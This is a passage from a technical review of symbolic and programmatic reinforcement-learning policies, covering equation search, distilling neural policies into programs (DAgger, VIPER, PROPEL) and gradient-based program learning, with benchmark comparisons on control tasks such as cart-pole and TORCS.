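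But with only a few episodes per equation, a mediocre equation can get into the top group because its episodes happened to start in easy conditions. Petersen and colleagues tested something similar by adding random noise to the scores for the six-power expression. Their risk-seeking gradient still recovered the expression at high noise. Noise made luck matter much more for a rival method, which keeps a list of the best equations ever seen and trains the network to reproduce them. An equation with one lucky score can stay on that list indefinitely, whereas the risk-seeking gradient selects its top group from fresh samples each time.

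Researchers still use this selection, sometimes in altered form. *A machine learning framework for uncovering stochastic nonlinear dynamics from noisy data* (2026) keeps the top 5% but subtracts their mean score instead of the threshold. In the example above, the mean is 452, so this update would make the third, fourth and fifth equations less likely, even though they scored higher than 95 others. *LieDiscover* (2026), which searches for symmetries in equations, also trains on selected samples and notes that its update is in general no longer an unbiased estimate of the ordinary gradient.

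### Keeping the first symbol open

With so few training samples, the network may converge too early. The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the token probabilities spread out. The entropy at one step is −Σ p·log p over the tokens, which is zero if one token is certain and largest if all are equally likely. The standard bonus sums the entropies of all steps.

That sum has a weakness, which Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues call early commitment in *Improving exploration in policy gradient search* (2021). The network can collect most of the bonus by varying the last few tokens while the first becomes fixed. The first token is the top of the tree, so a network that always starts with a sine, for example, can try thousands of different contents for that sine but will never produce a plain sum of two terms. Landajuela and colleagues measured the entropy of the first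 token and found that it fell towards zero early in training.

Their correction multiplies the entropy at the i-th token by γ^(i−1), where γ is less than 1. If γ is 0.7, the tenth token's entropy counts 4% as much as the first's, so the network can no longer make up for starting equations the same way by varying how they end.

A second problem exists before training starts. Suppose the network is equally likely to choose an operator with two inputs, a function with one input, or a variable or constant. An operator adds one place to fill, a function leaves the number unchanged, and a variable or constant removes one. On average, the number of open places stays the same, so the expected length of an equation is infinite. Landajuela and colleagues found that, with a cap on length, the vast majority of equations ended up exactly at the cap.

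They therefore give the writer a soft preference for equations of about λ tokens. Beyond position λ, the program multiplies the weight of two-input operators by

exp(−(i − λ)² / 2σ²)

and before position λ it does the same to variables and constants, which would end the equation too soon. With λ = 10 and σ² = 5, a two-input operator at position 15 keeps about 8% of its original weight, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. This is a soft constraint, because the writer can learn to overcome it if longer equations score better. A cap on length is a hard constraint.

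On the same 12 test expressions, the two changes had these effects:

| | Standard bonus | Weighted bonus | Length preference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact expression recovered | 83.8% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 88.4% |
| Training steps needed | 593 | 546 | 516 | 429 |
| Length of the best expression | 19.9 | 19.2 | 16.2 | 14.1 |

The gain in recovery is modest. For policies that people are supposed to read, it probably matters more that the equations are almost a third shorter, even though the score does not penalize complexity. Deep symbolic policy uses both ideas. *Noise-Resilient Symbolic Regression with Dynamic Gating Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later added a third term for the entropy of the whole equation, to make the network try completely different sequences as well as variations on a good one.

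### Finding the constants

A library of tokens can list the operators and variables, but constants can take any value. In symbolic regression, the network can leave a placeholder for each constant, and a standard optimiser then fills in the values before the equation is scored. Hayes and colleagues say this step typically takes the most computation in the search, although testing each value only requires recomputing a formula on stored data.

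In control, testing each value of a constant requires running new episodes. Deep symbolic policy avoids most of these episodes by giving the network a few ready-made constants during the search and tuning the constants afterwards, with methods such as Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next values to try. This approach has a milder form of the drawback described in the previous section for the single constant 2.5. Tuning can change a 10 to an 11.3, but it cannot recover an equation that the search dropped because it only works with constants outside the ready-made set.

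*DisCo-DSO* (Pettit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) chooses a candidate's structure and numbers together. When the network samples a token that needs a number, such as the threshold in a decision tree, it uses a second output to sample the number too. Each candidate needs only one evaluation, and the network can learn which numbers go with which structures. Pettit and colleagues report better results than with separate tuning on every task they tried, including decision-tree policies for control.

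### One motor at a time

A robot with several motors needs an equation for each. If the library has |L| tokens, each equation has k tokens, and there are n motors, then the number of possible sets of equations is

|L|^(nk)

With 15 possible tokens, ten tokens per equation and one equation for each of three motors, there are 15³⁰, or about 2 × 10³⁵, possible combinations. The equations also have to work together from the start, because a good equation for the knee earns no reward if random equations for the hip and ankle make the robot fall immediately.

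Deep symbolic policy deals with both problems through a procedure called anchoring, which begins with a neural policy that already controls the robot well:

1. The writer searches for an equation for the first motor, while the neural policy controls the other two. The score is the return of this mixed controller.
2. The best equation takes over the first motor for good. The writer then searches for an equation for the second motor, with the neural policy controlling only the third.
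3. With two equations in place, the writer searches for the third, and the neural policy is no longer needed.

Each search covers |L|^k equations, so n searches cover n × |L|^k. In the example, three searches of 15¹⁰ equations make about 1.7 × 10¹². An equation only has to earn a high return alongside the other controllers, so it can move its motor quite differently from the neural network, even though the original paper describes anchoring as distilling the neural policy. In the paper's comparison, equations fitted directly to a network's actions did much worse.

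Learning the equations one at a time has drawbacks. The first equation is chosen because it works best alongside a neural network, but in the finished controller it runs alongside two other equations. Later equations can adapt to earlier ones, but the procedure does not go back to revise the first, so it may miss a pair of simple equations that only work in combination. Engineers also have to train a neural policy first, which the symbolic policy was supposed to replace.

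### Scores in eight environments

The original comparison covers eight simulated tasks and seven neural algorithms. The symbolic policies had the best average rank, 2.63, and the highest average normalised reward, 0.96. The claim in the paper's abstract that they outperform all seven algorithms is based on these averages.

In *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison. They took the equations' scores from the original paper and obtained new scores for the neural algorithms. Each score is an average over 1,000 episodes. The table shows the scores of the equations, TD3 (a neural algorithm that did well in both comparisons) and the best of the seven in each task. The size column is the number of operators, variables and separate constants in an equation, excluding factors that multiply a term, averaged over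 the motors.

| Task | Motors or engines | Size | Equations | TD3 | Best neural score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1 | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mountain car | 1 | 4 | 99.1 | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| Pendulum | 1 | 8 | −155.4 | −155.1 | −145.5 |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 1 | 1 | 9,150 | 9,359 | 9,360 |
| Pendulum swing-up on a cart | 1 | 19 | 891.9 | 892.3 | 892.9 |
| Lunar lander | 2 | 6.5 | 261.4 | 272.1 | 276.9 |
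| Hopper | 3 | 12 | 2,122 | 2,744 | 2,744 |
| Bipedal walker | 4 | 12.5 | 311.8 | 314.2 | 314.2 |

Several of the equations are very short. The one for the cart-pole has a size of 3, the same as "force = 10 × angle + angular velocity". The one for the double pendulum, two hinged rods balancing end to end on a cart, has a size of 1. An equation of that size has only one variable and a factor, so the push on the cart is proportional to a single reading, yet it earns 98% of the best score. Perhaps the most surprising result is the bipedal walker, a two-legged robot that walks nearly as well with four equations of moderate length as with the best network. Equations this short also make it possible to analyze their stability mathematically, which the original paper does.

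The equations clearly fail only on the Hopper, where they score 2,122 points, more than a fifth below the 2,742 points of the best neural method in the original comparison. Anchoring may be the cause, but the equations for the bipedal walker, which has one more motor, lose almost nothing. Running the same search without anchoring, or with the motors in a different order, would help show whether anchoring is responsible.

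### How much depends on the mountain car

The claim that the equations outperform the networks depends heavily on how the average treats one task. To combine tasks with different scales, rewards are normalised so that the worst method in each task gets 0 and the best gets 1. In seven of the eight tasks, the worst method is the equation fitted to a network's actions, and it does so badly that all reasonable policies score near 1. On the cart-pole, for example, its raw reward is 212, while every other method gets about 1,000.

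The fitted equation works well on the mountain car. Scores in the table of Guo and colleagues range from 93.6 to 99.1, the score of deep symbolic policy, so the normalized scale from 0 to 1 covers 5.5 points. TD3 scored 93.9, which is 0.05 on this scale but would be 0.95 if the scale started at zero points.

Leaving the mountain car out of the original comparison reverses the order at the top: TD3 averages about 0.97 and the equations about 0.96. With the newer neural scores from Guo and colleagues, the change is larger:

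| Method | All eight tasks | Without the mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Deep symbolic policy | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| TD3 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| ACKTR | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| TRPO | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| PPO | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| DDPG | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| A2C | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The equation's lead on the mountain car task is real. The task gives 100 points for reaching the top of the hill and subtracts a penalty for engine effort, so the equation's score of 99.1 means its penalty was about a seventh of TD3's. But a result on one task is weak support for a general claim about eight.

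The published results for deep symbolic policy come from the best of 3n training runs on a task with n motors, which means nine runs for the Hopper and twelve for the bipedal walker. Keeping the best run is sensible for an engineer who needs only one controller, but a comparison should then give the neural networks several attempts as well. Guo and colleagues took the best of three runs for each neural algorithm. In their ranking of ten methods, which includes one of their own, the average rank of deep symbolic policy falls to 4.625, behind TD3 (2.875), soft actor-critic (3), their own method (3.5) and TRPO (4.125).

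The equations do about as well as good neural policies on six of the tasks, better on the mountain car and clearly worse on the Hopper. This is still impressive for controllers of this size, and an engineer who values readability could accept a few percent less return. The comparison includes no equations evolved by genetic programming, so it cannot show whether training a neural network to write equations produces better policies than that method.

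### Fewer episodes and more motors

Deep symbolic policy needs many training episodes. Guo and colleagues put the number at two million for each of the five tasks with one motor and 400,000 for each of the other three, not counting the tuning of constants. Hein and colleagues ran even more trials for the cart-pole, but they ran them inside a world model, whereas deep symbolic policy runs its episodes on the true simulator. The network that writes the equations could also be trained in a world model, though the search could then exploit the model's errors.

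For very short equations, so many episodes also make it hard to tell how much the network has learned. At one episode per equation, two million random draws from a library of 15 tokens would produce any particular five-token equation two or three times on average. Many equations can balance a cart-pole, so random sampling might well find one. Comparing the network with random search under the same rules and length preference would show how much training helps on the easy tasks.

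Training takes so many episodes mainly because the writer learns little from each one. A thousand time steps of control are reduced to one number, and most of these numbers fall below the threshold and go unused. Guo and colleagues adjust the policy directly by gradient descent, without a writer, so every time step can contribute. Their method needed between 500 and 3,000 episodes per task. They describe this as thousands of times fewer, which is true for the five tasks with one motor, where the factor is 4,000, but for the other three the factor is between about 130 and 400. The method also needs no neural policy as an anchor and reached 2,442 points on the Hopper, though its equations were about twice as long.

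Hayes and colleagues combine the equation-writing network with genetic programming, which can start from the network's equations instead of random ones. They also train the network in advance on a large collection of problems. They tested these additions on symbolic regression, so the savings for control are still uncertain.

*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also searches for each action's expression separately when a system has many actions. It applies this to the control of mobile phone networks, where a joint search over all actions would again become too large. It runs the searches in parallel, since each expression only has to match the neural policy's output for its own action. This is faster than anchoring, where the second search has to wait for the result of the first. However, no expression can adjust to the mistakes of the others, and errors that look small for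 each action separately may add up once all the expressions are in control.

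## Copying a trained neural policy into an equation or program

Distillation takes advantage of the fact that matching an existing network's outputs is much easier than searching for a high return. A trained neural policy, the teacher, controls the system for some episodes, and each state is recorded with the action the teacher took in it. A symbolic regression program or a decision-tree learner then looks for a readable policy that gives the same actions in the recorded states. It can score each candidate on the stored data without having the candidate control the system.

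The search minimises the difference between the copy's actions and the neural policy's, but engineers want a high return. A copy with a tiny error in its actions can still fail at the task.

### How a close copy can drop the pole

Take a cart of 1 kilogram with a metre-long pole of 0.1 kilograms, and a teacher that computes

force = 12 × angle + angular velocity

For small angles, gravity tips the pole further unless the force is at least the angle times the weight of cart and pole together. That weight is 1.1 × 9.8, or about 10.8 newtons, so a factor of 12 is just enough. Suppose the pole leans by 0.01 radians on average while the teacher is in control, and compare two copies that differ from the teacher only in this factor:

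| Policy | Factor | Average error in the recorded states | Pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 12 | 0 | stays up |
| Copy A | 10 | 0.02 newtons | falls |
| Copy B | 20 | 0.08 newtons | stays up |

Copy A's error is 0.2% of the maximum force of 10 newtons. But its factor is below 10.8, so the lean doubles about every 1.2 seconds and passes 0.7 radians in less than eight seconds. A search that ranks copies by error alone would choose copy A over copy B, which has four times the error but works.

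Copy A's error is proportional to the pole's lean, so it also grows as the pole falls. A more flexible copy, such as a decision tree, could output any action when the pole leans far, because the teacher never let it lean that far and the records contain no examples to fit.

Mistakes also matter far more in some states than in others. Suppose the pole is nearly upright in 990 of 1,000 recorded states, where either push would keep it up, and about to fall in the other ten. A copy that is wrong only in those ten states matches 99% of the teacher's actions but lets the pole fall whenever it reaches one of them.

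*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit on how much worse a copy can perform than its teacher. If the copy errs with probability ε per step in the teacher's states, and each step is worth at most one point, it can lose as much as T²·ε more points than the teacher over T steps. The limit grows with T² because the copy can err at any step, and one error can spoil all the steps that follow. With one error per thousand steps and an episode of 500 steps, a copy makes half a mistake per episode on average if it always recovers, but it can lose up to 250 points if it doesn't.

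### Two comparisons with direct search

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* tested equations fitted to a teacher's actions. They earned only 212 out of 1,000 on the cart-pole and −111 on the bipedal walker, where the direct search scored 312. The walker task deducts 100 points for a fall, so with the fitted equations the robot fell before making any progress.

The equations that Hein and colleagues fitted to their neural policy worked on the mountain car but failed on the industrial benchmark. The researchers collected 70,000 states and actions each for the mountain car and the cart-pole, and 100,000 for the industrial benchmark, while the neural policy controlled the world model. They used populations ten times as large as in the direct search. On the mountain car, the best fitted equations had a median error of 0.028 on actions that range from −1 to 1. On the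 cart-pole, the fitted equations did worse than the directly evolved ones at almost every level of complexity, and their results varied much more across the ten runs.

On the industrial benchmark, Hein and colleagues fitted an equation to each control separately, then combined the equations with the lowest total error without testing which ones worked well together. They also suspected the teacher network of exploiting errors in the world model, so even a perfect copy would have had the same fault. Both problems made the task harder for the fitted equations, but neither explains why copying worked on the mountain car and not on the cart-pole. This may be because the car loses only some time if it briefly pushes the wrong way, whereas the cart-pole can't recover once the pole has fallen.

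### Recording states while the copy is in control

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect data in the states that the copy itself gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The teacher controls the system, and the program fits a first copy to its actions.
2. The copy controls the system. The program records the states and asks the teacher for the right action in each.
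3. The program adds these examples to all earlier ones and fits a new copy.
4. After many rounds of steps 2 and 3, the program returns the copy that does best in validation.

A human expert would soon tire of step 2, but a neural teacher can label any number of states.

The extra loss is now at most about u·T·ε, where ε is the error of the best available copy on the pooled states and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over immediately. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If a single wrong push drops the pole for good, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

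*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) copies neural policies into rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, both in one pass and with DAgger. The two methods give nearly the same return on the acrobot, where the swinging motion tends to correct small mistakes. DAgger clearly helps on the cart-pole and is necessary on the lunar lander.

### Guiding a program search with a neural teacher

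Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (PIRL), apply the same idea to short programs that have to fit a template supplied by engineers. Their search, called neurally directed program search (NDPS), uses the copying error to choose between similar programs and the return to decide where to start and when to stop:

1. Train a neural teacher and record its actions.
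2. Generate a pool of programs that roughly match these actions, run each one, and start from the program with the highest return.
3. Run the current program and add the situations it meets, with the teacher's actions, to the data.
4. List programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and tune their constants to match the teacher. The closest match becomes the current program.
5. Measure its return. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the return stops improving, then keep the best program.

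The main test was TORCS, a car-racing simulator in which the policy reads 29 sensors and controls the steering and the accelerator. Each search had a twelve-hour time limit.

| Version | Lap time on CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time on Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Full NDPS | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| NDPS without a teacher | 2:07 | no program finished |
| NDPS without new data (step 3) | no program finished | no program finished |

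Removing step 3 hurt performance more than removing the teacher. The programs, template and teacher stayed the same when step 3 was removed, so this is some of the clearest evidence that one-pass copying fails because of the data.

Even with the right data, the best NDPS program did not solve the cart-pole task. It averaged 183 out of 200, below the required 195, while the network averaged 197.5. The published program does not use the pole's angle. It adds up the last few cart positions and pushes left if the sum is greater than the angular velocity, and right otherwise. This makes a left push more likely when the cart is to the right of the middle, although an engineer would expect the opposite sign. The rule may work as well as it does because a push to the left also tips the pole to the right, so for a while the cart's position can substitute for the missing angle.

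The TORCS programs also finished laps on unfamiliar tracks where the neural policy crashed. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) repeated the comparison with a reward that made the neural policy drive more slowly, and the neural policy then generalized to new tracks too. The programs' advantage may therefore have come from their lower speed.

### Weighting mistakes by what they cost

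*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) criticises DAgger for counting every disagreement with the teacher equally, even when the agent is driving a car near the edge of a cliff. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows how badly this can go wrong with an example, simplified here. An agent stands in the middle of a long corridor with a prize of 99 at the right-hand end and, just before the left-hand end, a side door leading to a prize of 100. The teacher walks left and takes the door. A policy that always walks left wins nothing, although it agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the door, while a policy that always walks right wins 99 despite disagreeing at nearly every step.

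The remedy is to give each action a price. Let V(s) be the return if the teacher controls the system from state s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be the return if the agent first takes action a and the teacher controls the system after that. The price of the action is V(s) − Q(s, a). If chance plays no part, Q(s, a) is the next reward plus V of the next state. Adding up the prices along one run of the copy then gives

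Σ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σ [V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − Σ rₜ₊₁ = V(s₀) − Σ rₜ₊₁

The intermediate values of V cancel, and V is zero at the end of the episode. V(s₀) is the teacher's return and the last sum is the copy's, so the losses at each step add up to exactly the difference between the two returns. Bastani and colleagues prove that the same holds on average when chance is involved. In the corridor, always walking left reduces the return by 100, and always walking right reduces it by 1.

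Their algorithm, VIPER, uses these prices to train decision trees:

1. Collect states as in DAgger, with the teacher in control in the first round and the latest tree in control afterwards.
2. Give each state a weight of V(s) − min Q(s, a), the price of the worst action available there.
3. Draw a new training set from the pooled data, choosing states in proportion to their weights.
4. Train a tree on this set with a standard algorithm.
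5. Repeat, and return the tree that performs best.

Suppose V is 480 for a nearly upright pole, and the worse push lowers it by 2 points there but by 460 when the pole is about to fall. The second state then appears 230 times as often in the training set. The weight equals the value lost through a mistake when there are only two actions, because the worst action is then the only possible mistake, but with more actions it can overstate the loss from a milder one.

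A teacher trained by Q-learning has an estimate of Q. For other teachers, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives to an action. This measures how strongly the teacher prefers the action, which indicates lost return less directly than an estimate of Q does.

On Pong, with the positions of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to win every point, while DAgger needed 7,967. On a cart-pole task in which the cart also has to move right, a tree with a single test earned the full 200 points. Bastani and colleagues also proved properties of several trees, which was their main aim. For the half-cheetah, the tree earned 4,014 points against the network's 4,189, but with 9,757 nodes it was too large to read.

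Newer methods still often build on VIPER, and it is a standard baseline for comparison. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends it to several agents that act together. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

### Keeping the teacher close to the program

Even the best copy can perform badly if no short program behaves like the teacher. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, call the loss of return the "distillation gap". Their method, PROPEL, tries to keep it small by building each new teacher around the current program:

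1. Start with a program π, usually a simple controller written by hand.
2. Add a neural correction f, so that the action is π(s) + λ·f(s), where λ is a small constant. Train f to raise the return while π stays fixed.
3. Use DAgger to fit a new program to the sum of the two.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new program, and repeat.

A small λ keeps the teacher near a policy that the language can already express. For example, if the two-term cart-pole equation lets the cart drift, the network only has to learn a small correction for position, and the next program can include it as a third term. According to the paper's theorem, errors in step 3 do not accumulate over rounds. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy and so has no poor local optima, but this is rarely true of control tasks.

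The comparison covers five TORCS tracks with 25 runs per method. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and, in brackets, the share of runs that crashed. A dash means more than half of the runs crashed.

| Method | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 313 (0%) | 323 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
| Neural policy | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
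| NDPS | 108 (24%) | 127 (28%) | 163 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| VIPER | 84 (24%) | 88 (28%) | 111 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| PROPEL, programs | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |
| PROPEL, trees | 78 (4%) | 79 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 119 (24%) | 236 (36%) |

NDPS and VIPER have the same crash rates as the neural policy because they copy it. PROPEL avoids most of these failures, largely because it starts from a hand-written controller that is slow but never crashes. When PROPEL started from a trained network instead, it also failed on several tracks. The lap times on the first three tracks somewhat overstate PROPEL's advantage, because a crash counts as an infinitely long lap, which raises the median for methods that crash more often. A fairer test would train the teacher for NDPS and VIPER as a correction to the same hand-written controller, then copy that teacher once.

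PROPEL gives experts an unusually direct way to contribute what they know: they write a cautious controller, and the method makes it faster. The final program can still depart from the original because the method does not protect particular terms or signs.

### Fitting equations during training

Dutta, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *S-REINFORCE*, fit equations while the network is still learning. The network gives a probability for each action, and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, raises the probability of actions that led to high returns. The full procedure runs for 2,000 episodes:

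1. For the first 400 episodes, train only the network.
2. From then on, use genetic programming every ten episodes to fit equations to the network's action probabilities in the latest episode.
3. Between episodes 500 and 1,800, let the equations choose the actions in every tenth episode, and train the network on the result.
4. At the end, keep the network, the equations or both.

In step 3, the network learns from actions it did not choose, so the program weights each action by the network's probability for it divided by the equation's. If the network gives a push a probability of 0.6 and the equation gives it 0.8, the weight is 0.75.

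On the cart-pole, the method found these equations:

probability of a push to the right = 0.48 + 2 × angle + 0.595 × angular velocity

probability of a push to the left = 0.52 − 2 × angle − 0.595 × angular velocity

The signs are what an engineer would expect, and the variables are the same as in the two-term equation. But the formulas can give values outside the range from 0 to 1. Dutta and colleagues replace negative values with 0.5. The formula for the push to the left gives a negative value when the pole is leaning or falling hard to the right, which is when a push to the left does the most harm.

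S-REINFORCE averaged 198 points on the cart-pole, compared with 189 for plain REINFORCE, and −110 on the acrobot, compared with −162. Neither method came close to a safe landing on the lunar lander, where S-REINFORCE scored −275 and REINFORCE −295, a difference much smaller than the spread between runs. The paper doesn't report separate scores for the equations acting without the network, so these results support using the equations to aid training but not to replace the network. Each fit uses only the latest training episode and gives no extra weight to critical states, so the equations may have the same weaknesses as other one-pass copies.

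### Is copying flawed in principle?

Hein and colleagues conclude that fitting equations to a teacher works only for small and simple problems. Dutta and colleagues describe an "objective mismatch", because the search optimizes imitation while the user wants return. A result from Bastani and colleagues weakens this objection considerably. If each mistake is correctly weighted by the return it loses, and mistakes are measured in the states the copy visits, the copying error equals the lost return. In practice, however, the weights depend on estimates of Q for actions that a good teacher almost never takes, and the states the copy visits change every time it is refitted.

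The form of the policy limits how closely it can match the teacher, however good the data. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER produces poor trees when a tree cannot approximate the teacher well. A good short policy may still exist, but if it works quite differently from the network, a method that looks for a close match is unlikely to find it. For the bipedal walker, good equations exist even though fitting failed, but it is unclear whether it failed because of the data or because the teacher's way of walking has no short formula. Repeating the fit in the same equation language, but with DAgger's data and VIPER's weights, would help to separate the two explanations.

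For now, the case for copying is strongest when the readable policy can be large, as with VIPER's trees, or when small mistakes do little harm. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) use copying to produce small programs of many kinds as baselines in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They find that no kind gives the best trade-off between interpretability and performance on every task. Some recent work still measures only agreement. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) copies simulated creatures' neural policies and scores each copy by the percentage of actions that match, although the policy that always walks left down the corridor would also score very high on this measure.

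Copying also makes it harder to use domain knowledge to correct a teacher. If the teacher has learned to follow the opponent's paddle in Pong, a faithful copy will follow it too. An expert can forbid the copy to use the paddle's position, but this increases the copying error wherever the teacher relies on that shortcut. The search will therefore favour the allowed expression that best reproduces the shortcut.

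## Learning a program directly by gradient descent

Distillation trains the program to imitate a teacher, which may work in a way that no short program can reproduce. Gradient descent can instead train the program directly on the reward, as it does a neural policy. This works for the constants of an equation, because changing a factor from 10 to 10.1 changes the force only a little. It doesn't work for the program's structure, because the choice between "+" and "if" is discrete and the return has no derivative with respect to it. Conditions cause a similar problem. If a rule pushes right when the angle is above 0.1 radians, moving the threshold to 0.1001 leaves the action unchanged in nearly every state.

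Gradient descent can search over programs by training all the candidates at once, as a mixture. The policy's output is a weighted average of the candidates' outputs, with weights that add up to 1. Because the weights are continuous, gradient descent can shift them towards the candidates that produce more reward while it tunes the constants inside each one. A condition x > 0 is softened in the same way. Its first branch gets the weight σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as x increases, and its second branch gets the rest. After training, a step called hardening or discretisation keeps the candidate with the largest weight and discards the others.

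The trouble is that a mixture can work well when the winning candidate does not. Take the cart and pole from the previous section, which need a force of at least 10.8 newtons per radian of lean, and mix two candidates:

candidate A (weight 0.6): force = 2 × angular velocity

candidate B (weight 0.4): force = 30 × angle

mixture: force = 12 × angle + 1.2 × angular velocity

The mixture holds the pole up, but hardening keeps only candidate A. Candidate A applies no push when the pole is leaning but not moving, so the pole falls. Further training cannot fix this because it would only change the 2, and the equation would still not include the angle.

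### Cutting an equation out of a network of operators

ESPL, the method of Guo and colleagues, starts from a network whose units compute sines, cosines, exponentials, logarithms, products and quotients instead of tanh. Weighted sums between the layers supply the additions and constants. The full network is one long equation, and deleting connections shortens it. Every layer also receives the original state variables and the results of all earlier layers, so a simple term such as the angle can reach the output directly. For a robot with several motors, ESPL jointly trains one such network per motor.

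Each connection has a probability p of staying. The program draws a 0 or a 1 for each connection and multiplies its weight by the result, so the expected number of surviving connections is the sum of all the p. Training adds a penalty of

max(Σp − l, 0)

where l falls during training from the full number of connections to a small target. A more common penalty, on the size of the weights, also shrinks constants that the equation needs. When Guo and colleagues tried it, the score on the bipedal walker fell from 309 to 7.

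A draw of 0 or 1 has no derivative either. The straight-through trick therefore uses the hard value to compute the action, but computes the gradient as if it were a smooth value between 0 and 1. The policy is thus always a hard equation during training, though the equation varies from draw to draw. By the end, nearly every p had reached 0 or 1, so hardening changed almost nothing.

Quotients and logarithms need special handling because their magnitude can grow without bound as the denominator or the logarithm's argument approaches zero. In ESPL, a quotient returns 0 whenever the denominator is below 0.01, which includes every negative denominator. The penalty for entering such regions stayed very small in training, but an engineer who uses a printed equation in a controller should include these exceptions too.

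For the cart-pole, ESPL found

force = 17.17 × angle + 1.2 × angular velocity

before a final tanh that limits the action. The variables and signs are those of the two-term equation. The mountain-car equation looks stranger:

force = 8.06 × sin(9.73 × velocity − 0.18) + 1.26

In Gym, the car's speed never exceeds 0.07. Within that range the formula changes sign only once, at a velocity of about 0.002, so it amounts to the familiar rule of pushing in the direction of motion.

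ESPL scored higher than deep symbolic policy on four of the eight tasks, lower on three and the same on the cart-pole. Its score of 283.6 on the lunar lander was also higher than those of all seven neural algorithms. On the racing simulator TORCS, it completed three tracks in 77, 80 and 108 seconds, about as fast as the best PROPEL trees, without starting from a hand-written controller. But Guo and colleagues don't report crash rates, which were PROPEL's main advantage, or results for the two tracks where most of the copied policies crashed.

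A neural network was also trained to produce the equation's constants from a few trial episodes, so that one system could handle carts with different poles and motors. The cart-pole equations always had the same two terms. The factors multiplying them both grew when the pole was longer or the motor weaker, as an engineer would expect.

### Programs with branches

An equation made of smooth operators represents "if" statements poorly. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* (Qiu and Zhu, 2022) instead builds a weighted mixture of programs from the rules of a small language. In its method, π-PRL, a program is either a controller or "if B then controller, else program", where B tests whether a weighted sum of state variables is above zero. Wherever the word "program" appears, both forms are possible, and each gets a weight. Training alternates between adjusting the constants and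 adjusting the weights on the forms. The method then keeps the most likely form at each place, from the top down, and retrains the constants of the resulting program.

Engineers can build in domain knowledge by choosing which kinds of controller a program may use. One option is a PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry, which responds to the current error, its sum over time and its rate of change. To swing up a pendulum, π-PRL learned to apply a constant torque until the pendulum neared the top and then switch to a PID controller. Qiu and Zhu found that a PID controller alone could not do the task.

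For robots that are harder to control, the controllers are blends of pretrained skills. The program that steers a four-legged "ant" through a cross-shaped maze has three branches, one of which is "95% up, 5% left". The conditions are readable, but "up" and "left" are neural networks. The program for a running robot that has to clear hurdles was "95% forward, 5% jump", with no condition. Much of the success comes from these skills. The ant ended its maze runs at 10% of its initial distance from the goal on average, compared with 87% when linear formulas replaced the skills.

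Training the whole mixture took fewer steps than training the final program's structure from scratch on three of the four tasks, but twice as many in the maze. For an ant that has to reach a random point, the search took 2 million steps and the retraining 1.5 million, while training from scratch took 4 million. Qiu and Zhu report that the retrained programs recovered the mixture's performance.

### A loss that further training did not repair

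Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) reran π-PRL in *DiPRL* and got a different result. On the random-goal task, the mixture earned an average reward of 337 in the first half of training. Hardening cut this to 237, and it recovered only to 265 in the second half. In the maze, the reward fell from 363 to −506 and then recovered to −224. The table shows how far the robot, or the object it was pushing, ended up from the goal. The last column is for their own method, DiPRL.

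| Task | π-PRL mixture | After hardening | After further training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, random goal | 1.84 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 0.99 |
| Ant, cross maze | 2.79 | 6.29 | 4.43 | 1.76 |
| Running over hurdles | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Pushing a puck | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Hu and colleagues explain that the extracted program has lost too many branches to express a good policy, the same fault as in the two-candidate example.

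Several differences may explain why Hu and colleagues' results disagree with Qiu and Zhu's. The original π-PRL keeps its conditions soft even in the final program, so neighbouring branches still blend, whereas Hu and colleagues replace them with hard thresholds. Hu and colleagues also don't mention pretrained skills. In the maze, they allowed 5 million training steps, while Qiu and Zhu needed about 8 million for the two stages. Too little training is unlikely to explain the random-goal failure, because Hu and colleagues allowed 6 million steps there, well above Qiu and Zhu's 3.5 million.

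### Settling on one program during training

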